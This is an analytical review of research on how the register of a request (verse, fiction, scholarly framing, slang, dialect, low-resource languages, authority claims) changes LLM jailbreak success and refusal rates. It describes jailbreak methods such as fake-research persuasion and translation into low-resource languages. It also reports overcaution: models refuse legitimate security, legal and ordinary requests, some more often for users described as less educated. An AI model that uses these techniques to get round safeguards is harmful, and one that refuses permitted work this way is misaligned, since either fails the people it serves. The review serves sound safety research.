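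A high ASR here doesn't always mean serious harm either. The highest rate for any kind of harm was 69%, for advice about elections. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard that MLCommons uses for its own grading, which treats election advice without a disclaimer as unacceptable even when it is correct. The standard also allows characters in a story to say things that a model may not say to a user directly. The judges in the humanities study used a shorter set of rules without that exception, although one of the five styles was fiction.

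### Why the ranking can't test the skill hypothesis

The ranking supports the skill hypothesis only if these 31 models are better at scholastic theology than at stream of consciousness. Galisai and colleagues didn't measure the models' skill in any of the five styles, so we don't know whether this is true.

Without such a measurement, the ranking is compatible with almost any explanation. Theology's place in it could mean that models are good at theology because its arguments have a rigid structure, or that they are bad at it and fail to notice where the argument is leading. Nobody measured the perplexity of the rewritten texts, so it is also unclear whether familiarity predicts the opposite order, as it might if rambling first-person prose is far more common online than medieval disputation. Even with these measurements, a ranking of five styles would be weak evidence, since an unrelated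 difference between the tasks could easily produce the same order.

### Stories and fan fiction

Studies of fiction show a similar pattern and leave much the same doubt. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, requests hidden in folktale-like stories had an average attack success rate of 71.3% across 26 models. The humanities benchmark tested a version of the same method on a newer set of models, and its success rate was no higher than 64.68%.

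Luo and colleagues did more to control for length in their fan fiction study. The attack success rate for fan fiction was on average 3.11 times the rate for the six older jailbreaks. The ratio fell to 2.21 when they compared fan fiction with polished, length-matched versions of the older prompts, so length is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The study has no plain-prose condition, so these ratios only compare one kind of jailbreak with others. They also don't separate the effect of fan fiction's style from the effect of asking for a story, which is an added task.

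### Scientific language and scientific authority

A scholarly request may succeed because it sounds expert, or because it cites people and institutions that a reader is supposed to trust. Expert language and trusted names often occur together, but a plainly written note can mention a Nobel laureate, and an anonymous paragraph can be full of technical terms.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (Ge, Kirtane and colleagues, January 2025) partly separated them. The researchers tried to get models to produce stereotyped remarks by giving them summaries of research that presented stereotypes as beneficial. The conversations began from neutral sentences, many of them from StereoSet, a test set for bias concerning gender, race, religion and profession. GPT-4 then scored each reply from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias). On 100 replies that people also scored,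 GPT-4's scores agreed closely with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.88.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0 without the summaries, and the table shows the average scores with them. The researchers repeated the test with summaries that a language model had written of invented papers.

| Model | Real papers | Invented papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
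| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| Command R+ | 2.30 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.31 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.59 | 2.42 |
| Gemini | 3.26 | No result |

Gemini has no second result because it failed to write the invented papers. The method didn't work at all on Claude or OpenAI's o1, which failed to summarise the real papers. The researchers also scored the replies with Perspective API, which automatically rates toxic language from 0 to 1. With real papers, average toxicity stayed between 0.07 and 0.18, so most replies were probably not openly abusive.

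These scores measure how biased the replies were, not how often a model refused. GPT-4o's average of 1.71 could mean that most of its replies were mildly biased, or that it refused more than half the time and gave extremely biased replies otherwise.

The method doesn't depend on a model having seen particular papers in training. GPT-4o's score was higher with invented papers, which can't have been in its training data, than with real ones. Ge and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the real papers helped, and this comparison can't rule that out because the invented summaries contained stronger stereotypes.

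The most useful result on register comes from changing one feature of the summaries at a time. Removing either the authors' names or the journal and conference names lowered GPT-4o's bias scores. Rewriting the summaries in language a schoolchild could follow raised its scores slightly. On this model, then, these names made the harmful request more effective, while the scientific style seems to have made it slightly less effective. The researchers suggest that scientific prose is less persuasive because it is harder to understand.

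That result runs against the idea that sounding scholarly weakens refusal, but the evidence is modest. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed under any of the three edits. Both models date from 2024, and the paper shows the distributions of scores but doesn't test the differences statistically. Even the simplified version included the argument that stereotypes are beneficial. The method supplies a reason to comply as well as a style, and the reason may well account for most of the effect.

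A formal tone alone doesn't seem to weaken safety behaviour much either. In *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025), polite or formal wording drew unsafe answers to 7.8% of requests from the HarmBench benchmark across 16 models, compared with about 10% for the original wording and 13.8% for a curious tone.

### Technical vocabulary

Technical language can make refusals more frequent. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, together refused 12.2% of the requests.

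Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. This is consistent with the idea that some technical words trigger refusals. However, the definition of refusal was broad and included vague answers that avoided practical detail.

The paper describes the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but its method doesn't establish that. The researchers searched the students' own messages for security terms and compared the messages that contained them with the rest, so the groups may well have differed in subject. The models refused 34% of requests about analysing malware and none of those about reading logs. Security terms are presumably more common in the malware requests, so part of the 19-point gap probably comes from the task.

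Another result in the same study suggests that individual words are only part of the explanation. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of security terms or a claim of authorization scored 0.57. One that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's wording and meaning, scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to a broader resemblance to harmful requests, which certainly includes subject matter and could include register.

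So the effect of a technical register depends on the terms used. Security terms, which are technical and sound threatening, are associated with more refusals. Replacing a trigger word with an obscure technical synonym might have the opposite effect. Because all the students' requests were harmless, the study can't show how technical wording affects a model's response to a harmful one.

### Claiming to be an expert

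Users can also state their expertise outright. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity represented the user as an expert. For the same question, the score was higher when the user claimed a relevant profession than when the user claimed an unrelated one, and this held for nearly all the professions tested. The finding doesn't show whether such claims make models refuse less.

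In at least two studies, requests that claimed authority were refused more often. Models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned being authorized or taking part in a sanctioned exercise, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But if the researchers retried only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may be ordinary variation between attempts.

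The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both security terms and a claim of authorization. The other published rates imply that the study had only about ten such requests, so the figure is very uncertain.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., October 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers took 1,000 harmless prompts from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench and sent each one on its own and again after an opening in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a national supreme court. They tested four models small enough for a court to run on its own computers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3 8B and Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland. They ran the models locally, so no provider's input filter could affect the results.

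Both claims led to statistically significant increases in refusals by Llama, Gemma and Apertus, and the supreme court claim had the larger effect on average. Without a claim, Qwen3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts, and adding either claim did not change this significantly. Rewording the claims had little effect, so it is unlikely that one particular phrase caused the increases.

The size of the effect depended on the language. With the supreme court claim, Apertus refused about 16 times as many prompts in French but only about twice as many in German. Llama refused roughly three times as many in both. If refusals depended on how credible a lawyer's claim is, the language shouldn't matter so much. Uneven safety training across languages is a more natural explanation, and the one the researchers favour.

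They also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs in the factual sections of Swiss criminal judgments. This is closer to a test of legal register because the texts are real legal prose. Gemma and Qwen3 almost never refused, with or without the claim about the user. Llama refused 18.8% of the English versions without the claim and 69.0% with it, so the claim made far more difference to Llama than anything in the paragraphs themselves.

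Campbell and colleagues offer two guesses about why a claim of authority would backfire. The claim may mark the request as sensitive, or models may have learned that people who attempt jailbreaks often make such claims. In the legal study, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the lawyer's claims than after an openly worded jailbreak. That seems to count against the second guess, but not decisively, because a jailbreak can arouse suspicion and suppress refusals at the same time.

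These results don't contradict the finding that named authors and journals made GPT-4o more compliant. That finding concerned the authority of evidence for a harmful conclusion, while these results concern the authority of a person asking a harmless question. The models also differed. All the studies made the authority explicit. None compared expert and beginner wordings of the same harmful request while keeping the claims, detail and purpose the same.

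### "Skilled" users in safety benchmarks

AILuminate divides its requests between "skilled" and "unskilled" users according to how they ask for harmful help, so it doesn't compare registers. According to Ghosh and colleagues, unskilled users ask directly, while skilled users have a basic understanding of AI safety and may offer a misleading reason for the request. The data company Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* likewise describes skilled users as people who try to get round safety filters. Bisconti and colleagues instead take the labels to describe how competent the user appears, which doesn't match the benchmark's own documentation.

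Skill here therefore means skill at manipulating a model, so someone who knows no chemistry could belong to the skilled group. A difference between the two groups would show how well simple jailbreaks work and reveal little about expert language. The poetry study also doesn't report its results by group.

If half of the "original" requests in the poetry and humanities studies already contain a simple attempt at deception, they aren't purely plain requests. The low rates of 8% and 4% show that most models handled those attempts, and that the later rewriting had an effect that simple deception did not.

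*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026), a biology benchmark, comes closer to recording real expertise. It contains 542 prompts written by specialists, of which models should refuse 398 and answer 144. Each prompt has a label for the technical skill of the person who would plausibly ask it (low, medium or high), and the prompts vary in tone from academic to casual. Researchers can use the labels to test whether models refuse apparent experts less often. But the expert and beginner prompts ask for different things, and an expert's question is often more dangerous because it is more specific. A fair test would need pairs of prompts that ask for the same information in different registers.

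### Styles of visual art

All the experiments described here tested text. With an image generator, a user can name a style of art without writing in it. "A harbour at dawn in the style of Turner" is an ordinary modern sentence, and the artist's name does not hide what the user is asking for. A system can also check the finished picture. A high ASR for requests disguised as theology or fan fiction therefore does not show how an image generator's safety filter would respond to the name of a painter or a period.

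## Are clumsy and nonstandard requests refused more often?

Most of the evidence does not show that models refuse a harmful request more often when it is misspelt or ungrammatical, and some points to fewer refusals. If polish made a model less likely to refuse, it should refuse these versions more often than tidy ones.

### Misspellings, slang and dialect

The first broad test was SORRY-Bench, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024. It starts from 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk, and rewrites each one in 20 ways. Six rewrites change the writing style, five add a persuasion technique, four encode the request and five translate it. The benchmark measures compliance, the share of requests that receive substantial help.

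The table shows how the six writing styles changed compliance on eight models from 2023 and 2024, in percentage points.

| Model | Original requests | Technical terms | Misspellings | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Questions | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +5 | +12 | +14 | +2 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 | 0 | +3 | +6 | −1 | +4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +10 | +8 | +5 | +3 | +2 | −4 |
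| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +10 | +1 | +9 | +10 | −1 | +8 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +17 | +12 | −4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +13 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −8 | +19 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +16 | +2 | −11 | 0 | −13 | +30 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +8 | +1 | 0 | +12 | −11 | +28 |
| Average | 36% | +14 | +3 | +1 | +5 | −4 | +11 |

Misspellings lowered compliance on only one model, Vicuna, by 2 points. With 440 requests in each condition, a change of less than about 6 points could easily be chance, so misspellings had no measurable effect on most of these models. The two clearly larger changes, on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, were both increases. Slang and dialect raised compliance by 9 to 14 points on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, but slang lowered it by 11 points on Mistral.

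Technical terms raised compliance on all eight models, and on every one of them by more than misspellings or slang did. Polish can't account for this, because a request in technical vocabulary is no better formed than the same request in plain English. A likelier reason is that technical terms replace words that models have learned to refuse, whereas a misspelt word is usually still recognisable. The technical versions may also have been more specific, which would draw fuller answers. (Threatening security terms, as in the cybersecurity students' requests, seem to be an exception.)

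A more recent test also found that typos have little effect in either direction. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, compared clean and mistyped versions of harmful prompts on three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In 27 of 294 pairs, the model refused one version but not the other. It refused only the mistyped version in 12 of these pairs and only the clean version in 15. Some of these responses might have differed on a second attempt even without typos.

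The cleanest comparison for dialect comes from Chinese. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) mainly studies an automated attack, but its baselines include 50 harmful requests translated plainly into Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese. In May 2026, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner gave harmful answers to between 0% and 8% of these (at most four of the 50), compared with 0% to 6% in English and Mandarin. Both models already gave almost no harmful answers in English, so this test could have shown that dialect weakens refusal, but not that it strengthens it.

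### The November 2026 audit

Most of the models in the SORRY-Bench table are long out of date. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) applied all 20 rewrites to 17 newer systems. Nine are separate models, and the other eight come from running four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0% of the original requests and an average of 13.4% across the rewrites. It complied most often with requests rewritten in slang, at 26.1%. Picking the largest of 20 results tends to exaggerate an effect, but chance would not usually produce a rise of 9 points.

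The table covers the eight systems whose averages Latif and colleagues publish. It gives the average compliance for each type of rewrite and the highest rate for any single rewrite.

| System | Original | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Translations | Highest single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 57.6% |
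| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% | 1.4% | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% | 1.8% | 41.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 58.6% | 61.9% | 97.1% | 0.9% | 32.6% | 98.0% |
| VibeThinker 1.5B | 83.0% | 87.7% | 97.1% | 6.9% | 25.9% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.5's overall average is below its original rate only because of the encoded and translated requests. The average over the 11 rewrites that stay in readable English is 18.3%. The five writing styles other than slang average about 18%, so misspellings and dialect probably made little difference to this model, although a rise in one style could have offset a fall in another.

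On all eight systems, average compliance was higher for the writing styles than for the original requests, by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 11 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Again, there is no sign that nonstandard wording makes models more cautious. But this is weak evidence about clumsiness in particular, because the average also includes technical terms and role play, the two styles that raised compliance most in 2024.

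Persuasion had much larger effects. For eight of the nine separate models, the rewrite with the highest compliance was a persuasion technique, with rates from 58% to 98%. These rewrites add an argument, a false purpose or an appeal to authority, so they change much more than the style. GPT-5.5 is the exception, with the same average compliance under persuasion as on the original requests.

GPT-5.5's low rate may not come entirely from the model's own refusals. Of the 440 original requests, the provider blocked 37 and another 54 came back empty, together about a fifth. If slang gets past the provider's filter more easily than standard English does, the filter could account for the 9-point rise. The rate also depends heavily on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge produced the 17.0% figure, but Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 3.4% of GPT-5.5's answers to the original requests unsafe, so many of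 the answers behind the higher figure are probably borderline.

### When low compliance is not refusal

Lower compliance with encoded requests can be misleading. In 2024, Mistral 7B, one of the least cautious models in SORRY-Bench, complied with 67% of the original requests but only about 2% of the same requests in Morse code. It is far more likely that the model couldn't read the Morse code than that it became more cautious. Xie and colleagues observed that most models answered encoded requests with nonsense, which counts as refusal under their definition.

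GPT-4o, a stronger model, complied more often with requests in two of the four encodings than with requests in plain English, by 12 and 16 points, and less often with requests in the other two, by 20 and 30 points. The model could easily produce this split if it reads some codes better than others, but a general reluctance to answer coded requests would not produce it.

The scoring also lowers these rates. In both SORRY-Bench and the 2026 audit, a program decodes every answer to an encoded request before the judge sees it. If the model answered in plain English, this turns the answer into gibberish, so even an openly harmful answer counts as no help. The audit's low rates for encoded requests, 1% to 7%, therefore reflect real refusals, failures to understand and answers garbled by the decoding.

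The same rule applies to a lesser extent to misspellings and dialect, where a model that misreads a request also counts as having refused it. This could explain why slang lowered compliance on Mistral. It also strengthens the result for misspellings, because any misreadings would have lowered measured compliance, yet it didn't fall measurably on any of the eight models.

### Languages that models know less well

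Languages offer a sharper test than spelling because models' skill varies far more between languages. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, such as Yoruba or Bashkir. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe prompts into such languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Xu summarises this result along with later work.

SORRY-Bench includes three languages with relatively few resources, Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, and the eight models fall into three groups on them:

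- Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, which struggle with these languages, complied 20 to 58 points less than in English.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemma and the two Llama 3 models, which handle them better, complied 20 to 60 points more.
- GPT-4o stayed within 4 points of its English rate.

The first group probably lacked the skill to give harmful help, while the second had the skill but not the safety training to match. GPT-4o has the skill and still refuses about as often as it does in English.

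Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, come closer to testing the hypothesis directly, because they also have a measure of each model's general accuracy in each language. They gave six models 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench in ten languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in six of those languages.

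| Model | English | Spanish | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 8.5% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
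| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 4.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

Accuracy and unsafe answers had a rank correlation of −0.70, so models gave more harmful answers where they were less competent, the opposite of what the skill hypothesis predicts. Some of the correlation may come from differences between models, since better models tend to be both more accurate and safer, but the pattern is also clear within each of the four open models.

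These rates probably understate the drop in refusals. Atil and colleagues labelled invalid answers separately and didn't count them as unsafe, so a model that tried to help but produced nonsense would look safe. That may be why Qwen2.5 7B gave fewer unsafe answers in Swahili than the larger Qwen2.5 14B, although it gave more in Bengali and Telugu. The Swahili figures are the least certain, because the researchers had no Swahili speaker to check the judge's labels.

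Results from 2026 show that the weakness has shrunk on some systems but persists on others. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translating a single request is now mostly ineffective. In the November audit, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all complied less with translated requests than with the English originals. The comparison favours the models, because a small translation model turned only the first 3,000 characters of each answer back into English, and harmful detail may have been lost in the process.

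In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the older open model Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The exact figures depend on how well the judge model, WildGuard, handles each language, but judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 80 points between English and Bashkir or Tajik.

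The decline may be sudden rather than gradual. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by available resources and found that safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers on every model they tested. But the amount of text isn't the whole explanation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used jailbreak prompts and found that only about half of the answers from at least one model were acceptable in Japanese and Korean, although both languages have plenty of text.

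Harmless requests measure refusal more directly, because the count doesn't depend on whether the model can produce anything dangerous. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the same neutral prompts in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity, which suggests that particular English words triggered the refusals. A Gemini model in the same study refused none in either language.

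Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that low skill makes a model more likely to refuse. They leave more doubt about whether high skill has a small effect of its own. Languages with little training text probably also had little safety training, which could hide a small effect of skill in the other direction.

An effect of skill should be easiest to see in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because their rates of unsafe answers vary little between languages. Sonnet 4 gave 12 unsafe answers out of 200 in English and 3 in Bengali, as the skill hypothesis would predict. But on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Atil and colleagues also used, it gave 2 in English and 4 in Bengali. GPT-4o was slightly less safe in Bengali than in English on both sets. If skill has an effect here, it is too small or too inconsistent for this study to detect.

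### How users write and what they say about themselves

Clumsy English may also affect refusals by suggesting, for example, that the user has little schooling or a first language other than English. A user can state such facts in perfect English, so an experiment has to vary the wording and the facts separately.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 harmless multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They mainly varied the facts about the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. For the same users, GPT-4 refused 0.03% of the time and Llama 3 8B refused 1.83%, both slightly below their rates without a biography.

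Many of Claude's refusals had little to do with harm. Its replies often described a question as outside the user's experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for other users. Some refusals look like safety behaviour, because they concerned weapons, drugs or nuclear power and went to less educated users from Iran or Russia. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the facts about a user from the wording of the biography. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these caricatured the people described, so the style may have changed along with the facts.

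Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to separate the effect of a user's dialect from that of their stated identity. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In three conditions, the user was a sales executive who said he was Black, White or Singaporean. In the other three, the user gave no biography, and the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

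Qwen never refused. Gemma explicitly refused only 38 times in about 13,200 replies, but it evaded the task another 1,705 times, for example by asking for the full prompt. The evasions break down as follows:

| Condition | Evasions |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| User says he is White or Singaporean (two conditions combined) | 848 |
| African American Vernacular English, no biography | 116 |
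| Standard American English, no biography | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 16 |

Removing the biography from the prompt explains most of the "dialect jailbreak" that Haq and Saldías describe, in which writing in dialect almost eliminates refusals. They compared dialect prompts that had no biography with standard English prompts that had one. When neither had a biography, African American Vernacular English drew slightly more evasions than standard English, and Singaporean English drew fewer.

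Stating the user's race did make a difference, however. The researchers estimate that calling the user Black rather than White, in otherwise identical prompts, raised the probability of a refusal or evasion by 7.5 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier finding that some models refuse harmless requests more often from people who claim professional authority. But asking for the full prompt looks more like confusion about the task than caution, so the study is weak evidence about safety training. The researchers also wrote only the instruction in dialect and tested no harmful requests.

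Research on personas usually concerns whose viewpoint the model adopts, which is a different question from this section's. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how people such as a Muslim or a disabled person would classify a text. Some personas drew more refusals than others, with Black and White people drawing the most, but the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, Llama 3.2 3B 0.1% and Qwen2.5 32B never. Newer models didn't always refuse less, and several Gemma 2 models refused more often than the first Gemma models. Refusal rates differ so much between generations that the 11% rate for Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, is a poor guide to how current models treat people who say they have little education.

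## Does greater skill in a style make a model less safe in it?

Greater skill in a style probably doesn't make a model less safe by itself. Training a model in a style often makes it less safe in that style, but this seems to happen mainly because the training examples lack refusals. Adding a few dozen refusals in the same style can restore safety while the model keeps nearly all of its new skill.

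Researchers can test whether skill affects safety by comparing models of different ability, or by training one model in a style and measuring what changes. Comparing models is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because a larger model has usually had different safety training as well.

### Do smaller models resist verse better?

In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same provider. They suggest that smaller models may miss the harmful request because they don't understand the metaphors, or may tend to refuse anything unusual.

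Their main example is the GPT-5 family's answers to the 20 hand-written poems. GPT-5 gave two unsafe answers, GPT-5 mini one and GPT-5 nano none, which is far too small a difference to establish a trend. They also mention the Grok family, but there Grok 4 Fast, presumably the smaller model, gave more unsafe answers than Grok 4 (nine compared with seven).

The 1,200 machine-made poems allow a better test. The table lists the models in each family from largest to smallest, going by product tier where the developer doesn't publish sizes. The last column shows the factor by which verse multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer (odds are the number of unsafe answers for each safe one).

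| Family, largest model first | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 1.1%, 2.2%, 0.8% | 6.1%, 3.7%, 1.5% | 5.9, 1.8, 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.3% | 5.5%, 9.7%, 0.6% | 2.8, 5.1, 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | 10.2%, 7.8%, 8.7% | 66.7%, 65.8%, 64.8% | 17.8, 22.8, 19.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 0.8%, 3.9% | 8.9%, 23.3% | 11.9, 7.5 |
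| Qwen3 Max, Qwen3 32B | 2.9%, 9.7% | 55.4%, 69.1% | 41.2, 20.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout | 5.1%, 11.5% | 43.4%, 49.6% | 14.2, 7.6 |

The attack success rate (ASR) in verse clearly rises with model size only in the GPT-5 family. Among the Claude models, the smallest had the lowest ASR but the middle one had the highest, and the three Gemini models' ASRs are within two points of each other. In the other three families, the smaller model gave more unsafe answers. Small models can evidently decode verse well enough to be dangerous, since gpt-oss-20b answered almost a quarter of the poems unsafely.

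The last column fits the skill hypothesis better, which predicts that a change of register affects more capable models more. In every family except Gemini 2.5, five of the six, verse multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by more for the largest model than for the smallest. The difference for gpt-oss could easily be chance, because the larger model gave only about ten unsafe answers in prose. Qwen3 32B gave 3.3 times as many unsafe answers as Qwen3 Max in prose, but only 1.2 times as many in verse.

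Larger models tend to be safer than smaller ones in prose but tend to lose much of that advantage in verse. This could be because they are more skilled at verse, or because safety training helped them more in plain prose than in other registers. They may also just have written more useful answers.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, a folktale study by the same group, found no substantial effect of model size. The attack success rate for the ten most successful prompts was 71.8% on large models, 72.3% on mid-sized ones and 66.4% on small ones.

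### Size and resistance to other jailbreaks

Work on other kinds of jailbreak gives no consistent answer either. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests each, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. With the templates, larger models were much safer. The ASR for Qwen2.5 fell from 71% with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 51% with 7 billion and 13% with 72 billion. Across the three Llama models, it fell from 66% to 17%.

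Those models differed in more than size. Pal ran the small ones locally in compressed form and the large ones through online services, using different text-generation settings for the two groups. Training also mattered. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an ASR of 25%, less than half that of the similarly sized Llama 3.2 3B, although some of the gap depends on how one scores incoherent replies.

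Templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 8 for the largest, the reverse of the pattern for Qwen3 in verse. This may be because small models can interpret the templates more easily than veiled verse. That explanation is only a guess, because Pal calculates that modest errors by the judge model could account for nearly all of the average difference between small and large models.

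The smallest Qwen2.5 model also gave confused replies, neither clearly refusing nor clearly helping, to 31% of the wrapped requests, compared with 1.4% for the largest. The smallest model was both less competent and less safe, much as the open models were in low-resource languages.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the trend:

- *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts that human attackers will succeed less often as models become more capable.
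- *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that one automated attack became more successful with size, rising from 33% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 55% on one with 32 billion.
- *JailBound* (2026) found that mid-sized models in three families were more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones.

None of these studies measured skill in a style, and model size is a poor substitute for it. Training a single model in a style avoids most of these problems.

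### Does asking for a particular style raise compliance?

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough work on training and style. Style there mostly means the form the user asks the answer to take, such as a list or a poem, while the request itself stays in ordinary prose. The study therefore tests something different from the poetry study, where the request was the poem.

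The researchers began with 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets. GPT-4o shortened each one to its harmful core, using only words from the original. The same method would shorten the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks" to "healthy snacks". The researchers then gave both versions of each harmful request to 36 models released between 2023 and early 2025.

The attack success rate was higher with the style phrase than without it for 32 of the 36 models. It rose most for the Mistral models, while for the Gemma and Llama models it rose slightly or fell. GPT-4o judged the answers, and two specialised safety judges produced similar trends.

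One objection is that a request without its style phrase is often a fragment. Given only "healthy snacks", a model may define the term or ask what the user wants, and it may respond to a harmful fragment in the same way. The ASR would then fall even if the model were just as willing to help. Cutting the style phrase sometimes removed other content too. In one of the medical examples that Xiao and colleagues print, the short version leaves out the patients' diagnosis.

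A second experiment partly answers the objection. The researchers selected 50 harmful requests by hand and added six styles to each. These are the average changes in ASR across the 36 models, in percentage points:

| Added style | Change in ASR |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

The baseline was still the bare request, which is a fragment, but asking for a list completes it about as well as asking for Shakespearean English does. If completeness explained the whole effect, the two styles should have raised the attack success rate by similar amounts.

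The ranking of the styles by effect also counts against the skill hypothesis. Lists had the smallest effect and Shakespearean English the largest, even though models are presumably better at writing lists. Gaps in safety training could explain this ranking, because the training data probably includes many examples of refusing requests for lists and few of refusing requests for Shakespearean English. This evidence is limited because the study used only 50 requests and didn't measure skill at this stage.

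Across the 36 models, the effect of the original style phrases had no significant correlation with model size or release date. If greater capability made models more sensitive to style, at least a rough correlation should have appeared.

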